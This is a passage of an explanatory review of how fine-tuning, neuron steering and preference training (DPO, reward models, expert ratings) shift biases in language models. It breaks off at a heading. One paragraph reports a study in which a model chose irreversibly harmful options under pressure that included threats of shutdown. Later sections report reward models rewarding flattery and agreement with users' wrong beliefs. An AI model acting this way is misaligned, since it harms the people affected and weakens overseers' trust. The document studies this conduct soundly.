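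They used the earlier test with balanced reasons to buy and to sell, but kept the direction of the bias in the score, which runs from −1 (always selling) to +1 (always buying). Qwen3-8B started at +0.575, meaning it bought about 79 per cent of the time. Adding −11.44 to the chosen neuron brought the score to −0.010, which is almost even. This changed 29.6 per cent of the decisions, and nearly all of them must have gone from "buy" to "sell" for the score to fall so far. A large Llama model went from +0.623 to −0.026. Two of the other three models were already close to neutral and needed no adjustment.

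Unlike fine-tuning, this method leaves the weights alone, and the user can reverse it or choose a different target at any time without retraining. Park and colleagues also compared a neuron adjustment with an instruction to be pessimistic, matching their initial strength. As the input grew from about 550 to 16,000 tokens, the instruction gradually lost its effect, but the adjustment did not. However, the right constant depends on the task. When the same model had to search company earnings calls and write a recommendation, neutrality required a constant of −34.42, three times the original adjustment.

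Neither method suits over-extrapolation, because both push the model's answers in one direction. That works if a model says "No" or "buy" too often. But a model that over-extrapolates will forecast too high after a rise and too low after a fall, so lowering all its forecasts would fix one error and worsen the other. Fine-tuning on thousands of different series can instead teach the model to respond less strongly to recent values. The results can't be compared directly, because Park and colleagues didn't test forecasting and Gao and colleagues didn't test buying decisions.

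### Stock returns: a correction that went too far

In their second experiment, Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B twelve months of returns on a stock in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and asked for the next month's return. They removed names and dates so that the model couldn't recall what had happened. They trained it on data from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 51,724 forecasts from 2016 to 2024. Testing on years after the training period is more demanding than testing on the number series, where the training and test data came from the same formula.

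The training targets, however, were much noisier because they were the actual later returns. Monthly returns in the test years averaged 1.1 per cent with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points.

To measure extrapolation, the researchers estimated how much weight the forecasts gave to each past month's return, after allowing for differences between companies and between months. A weight of 0.394 on the latest month means that if a share's return that month was 10 percentage points higher, the model's forecast was 3.94 points higher. They then estimated the same weights using actual returns in place of forecasts, to show how much weight the forecasts should have given to each past month.

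| | Latest month | One month earlier | Two months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.394 | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| With "rational investor" prompt | 0.430 | 0.138 | 0.042 |
| With warning about extrapolation | 0.234 | 0.070 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.120 | −0.062 | −0.037 |
| Actual returns | −0.048 | −0.020 | −0.026 |

The original model predicted that winners would keep winning, but they tended to do slightly worse the next month. The warning reduced this bias substantially, and the "rational investor" prompt increased it. Only fine-tuning corrected the direction of the forecasts.

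But fine-tuning also overcorrected the original model's bias towards recent winners, so the tuned model's forecasts are too high for recent losers. It gave the latest month's return two and a half times the weight that actual returns justified. For a share that had fallen by 20 per cent that month, its forecast was 2.4 points higher than for a share that had stayed level, while the actual difference was about 1 point.

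This overcorrection is small compared with the original bias. The gap between the model's weight and the actual one shrank by 84 per cent, from 0.442 to 0.072. The actual weight is also uncertain. It could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.10 to zero, so −0.120 is only just outside the range. And reversals may have been stronger in the training years, which included the financial crisis of 2008. If so, the model learned correctly from its training data and the market then changed. Gao and colleagues don't report the actual weight for those years, so we can't tell from their results whether the training was at fault or the market changed. Either way, anyone using the forecasts after 2016 would have faced the same overcorrection.

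Gao and colleagues present the result as a successful correction, in which the model learned the weak tendency of returns to reverse. They are right about the direction but say little about the size. A test that checked only whether the model still extrapolated would have missed the overcorrection.

The training was meant to remove bias, but it also seems to have introduced a new one, excessive optimism. The original model's forecasts averaged 1.1 per cent a month, the same as actual returns. The tuned model's averaged 2.9 per cent, which compounds to about 41 per cent a year instead of 14. Such forecasts are often too optimistic. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o predicted an average of 2.0 per cent a month for a sample of shares that returned 1.12 per cent.

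The researchers don't explain the rise, but the way they generated the forecasts may be responsible. Training on actual returns teaches a model how likely different returns are, including losses. But at test time, the researchers always took the model's most probable next token. Shares rise in more months than they fall, so the most probable answer usually begins as a gain, and the losses that should pull down the average rarely appear. Consistent with this, at least three-quarters of the tuned model's forecasts were gains of about 1 per cent or more. Randomly sampling many forecasts and averaging them would test this explanation. The one-step forecasts for number series showed no such shift, perhaps because each training target there was already the best forecast.

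The tuned model is also barely useful for predicting returns. If its forecasts were well calibrated, actual returns would be 1 point higher on average for each extra point in the forecast. With the original model, they were 0.074 points lower. With the warning about extrapolation, they were 0.098 points lower, so the prompt did not make the forecasts more useful even though it nearly halved the measured bias. After fine-tuning, they were 0.136 points higher, still far below 1. The tuned forecasts explained about 0.1 per cent of the variation in returns. A low figure is to be expected, because past returns contain very little information about future ones. In the same data, even an equation fitted directly to the past year's returns explained only 0.7 per cent.

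Gao and colleagues report no test of whether the model kept its general abilities. Park and colleagues did test this for their neuron adjustment, using seven sets of questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and finance, and no score changed by more than 1.6 percentage points. A similar check on the fine-tuned models would have been easy. It would also have been easy to test far transfer by giving the share histories to the model trained on number series, to see whether it had learned to extrapolate less in general or only in the kind of question it had practised.

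## Can fine-tuning shift a leaning that has no agreed answer?

Some specialist questions have no reference standard, not even a rough one like a share's later return. One is whether engineers looking for a new material would do better to study living things or run computer simulations. A leaning is a consistent tilt on such a question. Northen and Wang measured this leaning in ten models, then shifted it in two of them by fine-tuning. Their experiment shows that a small model's stated preferences are easy to shift, but not that the new preferences are any closer to the truth.

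### Fifty bets on biology

The original plan was to ask models directly about their attitudes to biology, but some models gave canned answers as soon as they recognised a question about green ethics (Northen, 2026, *a plan b for ai safety*). Northen and Wang therefore presented the question as a series of bets. They wrote 50 prompts, each with a research goal in materials, energy, manufacturing or algorithms and six possible sources of ideas. For example, the prompt about a material stronger than carbon fibre lists three biological sources (the mantis shrimp's club, the silk of the bagworm larva and the skeleton of a deep-sea sponge) and three synthetic ones (computer simulation, libraries of synthetic polymers and a search of patents).

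The model fills in a table with several estimates for each source, including the probability p that it leads to something better than the current best and the return b if it does. The table also asks for the share of one's capital to bet on the source, which comes from a gambling rule called the Kelly criterion:

f* = p − (1 − p) / b

The benchmark's score, however, uses only the probabilities:

score = average p for biological sources − average p for synthetic sources

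A score of −0.10 means the model rated synthetic sources' chance of success 10 percentage points higher on average. Leaving out the returns can reverse the apparent preference. Suppose a model gives sponge skeletons a 30 per cent chance of a tenfold return and simulation a 50 per cent chance of a 1.2-fold return. Under the Kelly rule, it would bet 23 per cent of its capital on the sponge and 8 per cent on simulation, but the benchmark would record a preference for simulation.

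The ten models scored from −0.143 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to +0.224 (Claude Opus 4.5), where negative scores favour synthetic solutions and positive scores favour biological ones. Northen and Wang call a model neutral if it scores within 0.05 of zero, and they conclude that most models favour synthetic solutions. By that cut-off only three do, or four with GPT-4o, which they label neutral despite its score of −0.053. Six models score reliably below zero, which better supports the conclusion, as even some of the weak leanings are very consistent from prompt to prompt. But the two strongest leanings are towards biology, and the average of the ten scores is −0.01. Northen and Wang advise caution about Claude Opus 4.5's top score because the model also helped to write the prompts.

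### What the training changed

To build a training set, Northen and Wang collected 100 abstracts on subjects such as materials and algorithms modelled on nature. They then used software to find the most similar abstracts among about 3 million in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The search produced 6,636 papers, or about 22 million tokens excluding methods sections and references. They trained the two lowest-scoring downloadable models, Llama 3B and Qwen 3B, on this text. Each has about 3 billion weights. For training they used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights less precisely.

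Training on a quarter of the material, about 5.5 million tokens, moved Llama from −0.141 to −0.009. Qwen moved from −0.111 to −0.057 after training on only 544 question-and-answer examples. Northen and Wang suggest that Qwen moved less because its leaning was more consistent to begin with. The model's download page, Bioaligned Labs' *Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct-Bioaligned*, attributes the smaller shift to the question-and-answer format, although that format had the largest effect on Llama. A simpler explanation is that Qwen had about a tenth as much training text and one-fifth the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

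Both shifts are larger than chance variation between prompts would normally produce. For Llama, the reported t statistic is 4.23, which is the average shift divided by its standard error. The standard error is therefore 0.132 / 4.23 = 0.031, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.07 to 0.19. For Qwen, the same calculation gives an interval from 0.02 to 0.09.

Fifty prompts are too few, though, to compare one version of the training with another. The changes on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 0.031 × √50, or 0.22. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.05, a study would need about

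(2.8 × 0.22 / 0.05)² ≈ 150 prompts

Many of the differences between training settings are smaller than that, as the results for Llama show.

| Training material | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.141 |
| Quarter of the corpus, mixed formats | −0.009 |
| Half, mixed | +0.041 |
| Three-quarters, mixed | +0.029 |
| All, mixed (comparison of corpus sizes) | +0.032 |
| All, mixed (comparison of which weights to train) | +0.028 |
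| All, mixed (comparison of formats) | +0.082 |
| All, questions and answers only | +0.102 |
| All, running text only | −0.008 |

The default setting, which uses the whole corpus in mixed formats, appears three times, with scores from +0.028 to +0.082. Northen and Wang don't explain this difference of 0.054, which is as large as the entire shift in Qwen. Because of it, the comparison of corpus sizes shows only that a quarter of the corpus was enough to produce most of the effect. They also found that doubling the rank of the LoRA correction and the learning rate raised the score by 0.039, but this is uninformative too because the increase is smaller than the unexplained difference.

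The gap between questions and answers (+0.102) and running text (−0.008) is probably real, since it is twice as large. Northen and Wang conclude that the question-and-answer format works much better, whereas documents worked better in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal-welfare experiment. Which format is better depends on the goal. If the goal is a neutral score, running text alone almost reached it, while questions and answers overshot. Northen and Wang similarly describe the result for half the corpus as the maximum improvement, although it is further from neutral than the result for a quarter.

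They also tested Llama after every 100 training steps. The score rose to +0.063 by step 200, then fluctuated between −0.052 and +0.043 until step 1,100. They interpret the early peak as a temporary overcorrection, but it may be random variation. The ten scores from step 200 onwards averaged +0.007 with a standard deviation of 0.036, so the peak was about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, which is typical for the highest of ten random values. More importantly, stopping at a different step could have produced a model on either side of the neutral range.

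An average near zero also does not show how far individual prompts are from an even score. Before training, Llama's scores on the 50 prompts had a standard deviation of 0.112. The reported effect size implies that this rose to about 0.18 after training. Combined with the averages, these spreads put a typical prompt about 0.18 from an even score both before and after training. For Qwen, the distance stayed at about 0.13. The tuned Llama favours biology on some prompts and synthetic methods on others, about as strongly as the original favoured synthetic methods on nearly all of them. Training therefore removed the consistent lean without making the model more even-handed on a typical prompt. Some of the added spread may be random variation between answers, which running each prompt many times would reveal.

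The shift appeared in all four fields:

| Field | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | −0.172 | −0.010 | −0.153 | −0.088 |
| Energy | −0.158 | −0.030 | −0.101 | −0.055 |
| Manufacturing | −0.121 | +0.005 | −0.091 | −0.042 |
| Materials | −0.114 | −0.003 | −0.105 | −0.042 |

The table is evidence of a broad shift towards biology. There is no sign that the models learned where biological ideas are most useful. Learning that would probably have moved some fields much more than others. Northen and Wang see a consistent ranking, with the strongest leaning in algorithms and the weakest in materials, but Qwen's weakest was in manufacturing. With only a dozen or so prompts per field, most of these differences could be chance.

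The training did little harm to general abilities. On five standard tests of general knowledge, science and common sense, the largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, for Llama on easy science questions, and several scores rose slightly. None of these tests covers engineering judgement. Northen and Wang acknowledge that a tuned model might recommend a biological approach where a synthetic one is clearly better, but they did not test for this.

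Northen and Wang listed the small size of their models as a limitation, but the effect has since appeared in a larger one. Bioaligned, Northen's organisation, reports that the score of Microsoft's Phi-4, which has about 15 billion weights, moved from −0.1195 to −0.0020 on the same prompts. Bioaligned says the training used 6,160 examples of at most 2,048 tokens each, which makes at most 12.6 million tokens in total. Northen had guessed that the amount of text needed would grow in proportion to model size, which would have meant about 27 million tokens. The settings differed from those used for Llama, so this isn't a proper test of his guess, but it suggests that shifting a larger model's score also takes little training text.

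### Did the biology papers cause the shift?

Northen and Wang did not train a comparison model on unrelated text, so nobody knows how much of the shift came from the biology. Papers about synthetic polymers, in the same format and quantity, would have been a good comparison. If training on them had also moved Llama's score towards zero, the biology would have contributed little to the shift.

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, later made such a comparison for a different leaning. They trained one copy of a model with 7 billion weights on documents about how people, nature and AI depend on one another, and another copy on documents with similar reasoning but no living things in them. The test had 40 scenarios that pushed the model toward sacrificing one party's welfare for another's. The original model found the option that was good for everyone in 22 of them, the model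 trained on the ecological documents in 33, and the comparison model in 17. The difference between 22 and 17 could be chance, but practice at careful reasoning clearly didn't produce the rise to 33. This makes it more plausible that content also mattered in the biology experiment, though the evidence comes from only one training run on one model, with a different corpus and a different test.

Training text can also push a leaning in an unwanted direction. The two models in *Assert, don't describe* (2026) strongly favoured animal welfare before fine-tuning, and small sets of training text could either preserve or weaken that stance.

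Choosing the two lowest-scoring models raises another doubt. Extreme scores are often partly luck, so they tend to be less extreme on a second test even without training. This effect should be tiny here, because the chance error in Llama's original score was about 0.016, while the scores of the five downloadable models had a standard deviation of 0.078. Retesting Llama without training should move its score by less than 0.01, compared with the actual shift of 0.132.

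The method may not work as well on other models, because Llama, Qwen and Phi-4 all started out leaning against biology, with scores between −0.11 and −0.14. If training on the biology papers adds roughly 0.13 to any model's score, it would make a model that starts at zero clearly favour biology. Training a neutral model on the same papers would show whether the method moves models toward balance or just makes them more favourable to biology.

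### Stated probabilities and actual decisions

Northen and Wang say they don't know how the probabilities a model states relate to its decisions. They could have checked by asking the original and the tuned Llama for research plans, then having engineers count the biological proposals without knowing which model wrote each plan.

By October 2026, Northen and Wang had abandoned the score. They write in *Teach reality, not ethics* that nobody had validated it as a predictor of behaviour and that it "inverted on Phi-4". They give no figures, but presumably mean that the score and the model's behaviour moved in opposite directions. If so, the tuned Phi-4's near-perfect neutral score is a poor guide to how that model acts.

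They had also changed their minds about what the training could achieve. The biology papers were supposed to make models more inclined to preserve living systems.

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, now argue that teaching models how useful biology is to AI is unlikely to make them better stewards of the planet. Their study measured choices instead of stated probabilities. It gave models decisions in which one option did irreversible harm, and increased the pressure step by step, up to threats to shut the model down. A model with 30 billion weights that had not had this training never chose the harmful option without pressure, but chose it in 77 per cent of cases under the greatest pressure. This suggests that a leaning measured without pressure can be a poor guide to choices made under pressure.

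The new measure also has problems. Updating a software library lowered the untrained model's overall score for harmful choices from 0.250 to 0.196, even though the model had not changed.

### Why a neutral score may be the wrong one

Even if these problems were solved, and a well-controlled experiment moved a model from −0.141 to zero on a measure that predicted its recommendations, we still wouldn't know whether the model had improved. Zero is the correct score only if biological and synthetic sources are equally likely to succeed.

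If someone followed up all 300 sources in the benchmark and found that 20 per cent of the synthetic ones led to something better than the current best, compared with 10 per cent of the biological ones, the correct score would be −0.10. The original Qwen, at −0.111, would have been almost exactly right. Training would have moved Llama from 0.04 too low to 0.09 too high, more than doubling its error. If biological sources had instead succeeded more often than synthetic ones, both models would have needed a larger shift than they got.

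Northen and Wang designed the prompts so that both kinds of source would be equally plausible. As evidence that they succeeded, they point out that the models' scores fell on both sides of zero. But the scores could differ in this way even if one kind of source were more plausible. The disagreement shows that the prompts can be used to distinguish between models, but it doesn't show which models are right.

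The wording of the published example is a reason to expect a score below zero. Its biological sources are single structures from single organisms, while its synthetic sources are entire research methods. Simulation can screen thousands of candidate materials and bagworm silk is only one, so a forecaster with no preference between biology and synthetic chemistry could reasonably give simulation the better chance. A fairer prompt would compare bagworm silk with a particular synthetic fibre, or simulation with a survey of silks from a thousand species.

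The layout may also distort the score. Biological sources are always in rows A, C and E of the table, and synthetic ones in B, D and F. If a model lowered its estimates by 0.02 with each row, that alone would add 0.02 to the score, because the biological sources are one row higher on average. This position effect would change the scores before and after training alike, so it matters more for deciding which models are neutral than for measuring the shift. Shuffling the rows would remove the effect.

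A model can also get a neutral score while making very bad forecasts. A model that gave every source a 90 per cent chance of success would score zero, and so would one that gave every source 1 per cent. The score measures only the difference between two averages, so it doesn't show whether a model can identify the sources worth pursuing. On the download page for the tuned Llama, *Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct-Bioaligned*, Bioaligned Labs says that the training "corrects" a bias but concedes that a neutral disposition may not be best in every field.

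Researchers could build a better standard by collecting biological and synthetic research projects that began twenty years ago, matched for budget and breadth, and recording which ones beat the best technology of their day. A model could then estimate each project's chances from a description without names or dates, much as Gao and colleagues' model forecast returns for anonymous shares. This would turn part of the leaning into a checkable forecast. Engineers would still have to agree on what counts as better, since a new material may be stronger than carbon fibre but cost ten times as much.

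## What does expert feedback add, and what if the experts disagree?

When no formula or later outcome can settle a question, developers can still ask experts which of two answers is better. Experts often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one, and the comparison also shows the model what to avoid. Medical models have improved after training on pairs of better and worse answers, though few of those pairs came from expert comparisons. Psychiatrists who independently rated the same answers often disagreed, and the usual training methods hide this disagreement.

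### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Suppose a psychiatrist reads two answers to the same message and prefers A to B. A reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, turns many such choices into scores. The standard formula linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If they are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50 per cent chance of winning. If A leads by 1, its chance is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the experts' actual choices as probable as possible, by reducing this loss:

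loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If A scores 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the expert chose A and 1.31 when the expert chose B. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

The developer then uses the scores to train the language model. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the software adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because the scores are unreliable for text unlike anything the experts judged. Training therefore tries to maximise the average of

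r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. For any set of scores, a formula gives the model that maximises the quantity above:

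π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

An answer's score is therefore β times the logarithm of how much more probable the model has become to give it, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that question. The extra term cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss, with y⁺ as the preferred answer and y⁻ as the rejected one:

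loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

At the start of training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training moves the log-ratios to +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is now about 7 times as probable as it was, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47. The pair's weight in the next update has also fallen from 0.50 to 0.38, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong.

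### What the rejected answer adds

SFT makes every word of a target answer more probable, whether or not that word matters. DPO compares two answers, such as "This message should go to a physician" and "This message should go to a medical assistant". The contributions of the six words they share cancel, so DPO training acts only on the words that differ.

A well-chosen pair can therefore isolate a fault. *From Proof to Program* (2025) did this with GPT-4.1, which tended to rely on a computing tool's output instead of reasoning through a problem. The model rewrote parts of good solutions to take this shortcut, and the experiment kept only the rewrites that still reached the right result. Both answers in each pair were correct, so the model learned only about the reasoning. Someone correcting a bias could similarly pair two investment reports of equal length and quality, only one of which assumes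 that a recent trend will continue.

The contrast between the preferred and rejected answers has to be informative. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) argues that plausible wrong answers make better rejected examples than obviously wrong ones, because their reasoning resembles that of correct answers. If there are only two possible answers, such as "urgent" and "not urgent", naming the rejected one adds no information because the preferred one already identifies it.

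Other work suggests that the preferred answers matter more than the rejected ones. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that varying the quality of the rejected answers changed performance little when the preferred answers stayed fixed, while better preferred answers consistently improved it. They also argue that DPO has no direct way to promote a good answer that never appears in the pairs. This limits what experts can correct by comparing answers. If a model writes two forecasts that both over-extrapolate, the expert can pick the milder one, but the pair contains no unbiased forecast for the model to learn from.

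*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) helps explain when rejected answers matter by measuring how the preferred and rejected answers in DPO each moved small models towards their final behaviour. On new questions from the training collection, the preferred answers accounted for most of the change. On questions from a different collection, the rejected answers worked against the change early in training but drove it later. Rejected answers may therefore help a learned preference carry over to unfamiliar questions, although the measurements don't show whether the resulting answers were better.

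DPO can also lower the probability of both answers. The loss depends only on the difference between their log-ratios, so −1 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −3. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking DPO* that rejected answers often dominate the loss, so that training fails to make the preferred answers more probable. When both answers lose probability, it goes to other answers, which the experts may never have seen.

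### SFT and DPO on clinical tasks

Savage and colleagues tested whether DPO improves on SFT in medicine, using two small models, Llama3 with 8 billion weights and Mistral with 7 billion. They trained each model with SFT, picked the best version and trained it further with DPO. The tasks were to recognise urinary tract infections by a fixed rule, sort patients' messages, answer medical exam questions without seeing the answer options, and summarise hospital discharge notes.

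| Task | Llama3: original | Llama3: SFT | Llama3: SFT + DPO | Mistral: original | Mistral: SFT | Mistral: SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (% correct) | 7 | 28 | 36 | 22 | 33 | 40 |
| Physician or assistant (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Urgent or not (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Infection or not (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
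| Summaries (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. Mistral's F1 score for choice of provider after SFT is 0.52 in the paper's abstract but 0.58 in its results.

DPO clearly helped with exam questions and with choosing between a physician and a medical assistant. It added nothing on the infection task, which SFT had nearly solved, and it improved urgency decisions for only one of the two models. It took two to four times as much compute as SFT. Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO's contrasting examples teach more complex patterns.

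Their experiment cannot establish that explanation, because the DPO models also had a second round of training. The natural comparison would have been another round of SFT. Savage and colleagues did continue SFT until the error on separate examples levelled off, which makes it less likely that more SFT would have produced the gain. But their search for the best DPO model covered three values of β as well as four learning rates, which gave DPO more chances to find a good setting.

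An F1 score of 0.74 doesn't show whether the model sends too many messages to physicians or too many to assistants, so the gain may not have reduced any bias.

No clinician chose between two model-written answers to create the training pairs. For the messages, one physician supplied the right label, and the rejected answer was the other label. For the exam questions, the preferred answer came from the answer key and the rejected one was a wrong option picked at random. For the summaries, GPT-4 wrote the preferred version and a weaker model, Llama2, wrote the rejected one. GPT-4 then graded the results, so the ratings may have risen partly because the summaries became more like GPT-4's own writing. The experiment therefore supports DPO as a training method but provides little evidence about the value of experts' preferences.

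Savage and colleagues also wrote that the leading commercial providers did not offer DPO. That is no longer a general obstacle, since the GPT-4.1 experiment in *From Proof to Program* used OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

### What clinicians prefer

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studies 26,804 comparisons in which more than 736 clinicians chose between answers from 13 models without knowing which model wrote which. The clinicians also scored the answers on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. For 5,168 of the comparisons, the researchers had enough information to compare each choice with the same clinician's scores.

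The preferred answer scored no higher than the rejected one on harmlessness in 46.0 per cent of cases and on accuracy in 39.0 per cent. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety. But most of these cases were ties. The preferred answer scored worse on harmlessness in only 4.0 per cent of cases and on accuracy in only 2.1 per cent. If two answers are equally safe, a clinician can reasonably choose the clearer one. This is a problem for training because the choice alone doesn't show whether the clinician was rewarding safety or style.

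Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the clinicians' choices from different features of the answers. Accuracy and harmlessness together gave a fit of 0.55, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Length, clarity and completeness gave 0.59, and all the features together gave 0.73. The researchers call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but completeness is more than that in medicine, where an answer that omits a warning sign can be dangerous. The two groups of features also overlap heavily, since their separate figures add up to far more than 0.73. Clinicians did tend to choose longer answers, though, so a reward model could learn to favour length for its own sake.

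### Faults that raters and reward models share

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measured how far reward models exaggerate such tendencies, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair. The reward models' choices conflicted with the majority's in 39.4 per cent of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness.

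Part of the cause was the human choices used for training. When only one answer in a training pair had list formatting, people chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model can turn a slight preference like this into a strong rule, especially if the feature is easier to detect than good medical or financial reasoning.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took pairs of answers without a given fault, used GPT-4o to add the fault to the rejected answer, and trained the models on the new pairs. Average conflict with human judgements fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for list formatting and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. The researchers attribute both increases to overcorrection,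 because the reward models had not originally favoured these features more than people did.

The design of the new pairs may have limited how much bias they corrected. People had already rejected the second answer before GPT-4o made it vaguer or longer, so a reward model could often rank the pair correctly without learning anything about vagueness or length. Pairing an answer with a vaguer or longer copy of itself would give a clearer training signal.

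*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults in five reward models, including some of the best available. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, marked down long answers even when they were correct. The models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. This is a serious fault in medicine or forecasting, where a good expert often has to express uncertainty.

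Fein and colleagues tried a repair that needs no retraining. They measured the average difference between a reward model's internal activity on long and short correct answers, then subtracted activity along that direction before the model produced its score. This weakened the link between length and score, with almost no loss of general accuracy. The repair failed for flattery. The reward models still preferred a user's wrong suggestion between 24 and 63 per cent of the time on questions they could otherwise answer. Removing the tendency to agree also made them less likely to agree with users who were right.

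Agreeing with users can make a model less accurate. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had six older models talk to simulated patients. When the patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 73.8 per cent for GPT-4o and from 64.0 to 25.0 per cent for GPT-3.5. In every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief. This is less convincing evidence than the fall in accuracy, because there were only three wrong options and the patient believed the most plausible one. A reward model that scores agreement highly would make the problem worse, though the experiment doesn't show that preference training caused it.

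### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

All these repairs assume that experts agree about what a good answer is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in mental health. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from attention difficulties to suicidal thoughts, varying each problem's severity and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each produced 90 answers. Three certified psychiatrists practised with the scoring guide together for 90 minutes, then independently rated all 360 answers on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written them.

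The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly regard values below 0.40 as poor. Agreement on the eight scales ranged from 0.087, for whether the answer made the limits of an AI system clear, to 0.295, for whether it showed careful listening. Agreement on the severity of potential harm was 0.186. Even when averaged, the three psychiatrists' ratings had a reliability of only 0.223 to 0.556.

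Jafari and colleagues report the greatest disagreement on suicide and self-harm. In their figures, however, disagreement was very slightly higher for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. Ratings of those answers were an average of 0.602 points from the mean of the three ratings, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. Disagreement was lowest for answers about attention difficulties, at 0.461. The difference between suicide and attention difficulties is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. For comparison, ratings of 4, 4 and 3 would give 0.44, and ratings of 5, 4 and 3 would give 0.67.

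In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three different clinical philosophies. Expert A put safety first and usually passed an answer that avoided harm, even if it offered little therapeutic help. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold answer as a failure if it made them close the chat. Expert C emphasised cultural context and said that a chatbot knows almost nothing about a user's circumstances.

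These differences were clearest in the ratings for AI limits. Expert C gave a high mark only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Expert A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. On this scale, A's average was 3.8 and C's was 2.1. Both positions are reasonable, and as Expert B pointed out, there is no objective test of a good response that could decide between them.

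The figures may overstate how much this disagreement would affect preference training. The intraclass correlation falls if one rater is consistently stricter than another, even if both rank the answers in the same order. Comparing answers in pairs removes that difference. If C marked every answer 1.7 points lower than A, they would still agree on every pair. The correlation also depends on how much the answers vary. If four capable models all write fairly good answers, the answers differ little in quality, and ordinary half-point disagreements produce a very low correlation.

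The study is also small. Only one psychiatrist represents each philosophy, so it's impossible to separate a school of thought from an individual's habits. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States. Each rated every answer only once, so we don't know how consistent their own ratings would have been. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have used principles to justify scores they had given more intuitively.

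Jafari and colleagues describe C as consistently strict, partly because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78. They take these scores to mean that C saw the most harm. This part of their interpretation is particularly doubtful because their description of the method says that 5 is the best score on every scale, in which case C saw the least harm.

Poor agreement can have simpler causes than a conflict of principles. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients, and a standard measure of their agreement was slightly below zero. One of them, a specialist in digestive diseases, had marked 22 of the 41 cases as "comparable", mostly cases outside that specialty. Agreement was much higher in the other 19 cases, although some increase was inevitable once one rater's undecided cases were excluded.

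Physicians can also agree almost perfectly when they have a firm standard. In the study by Savage and colleagues, two physicians graded exam answers against an answer key and agreed 97.2 per cent of the time. Jafari and colleagues rightly call their study an existence proof. It shows that trained experts can disagree for considered reasons, but it included only three people, too few to show how common this is.

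### What happens to a split vote

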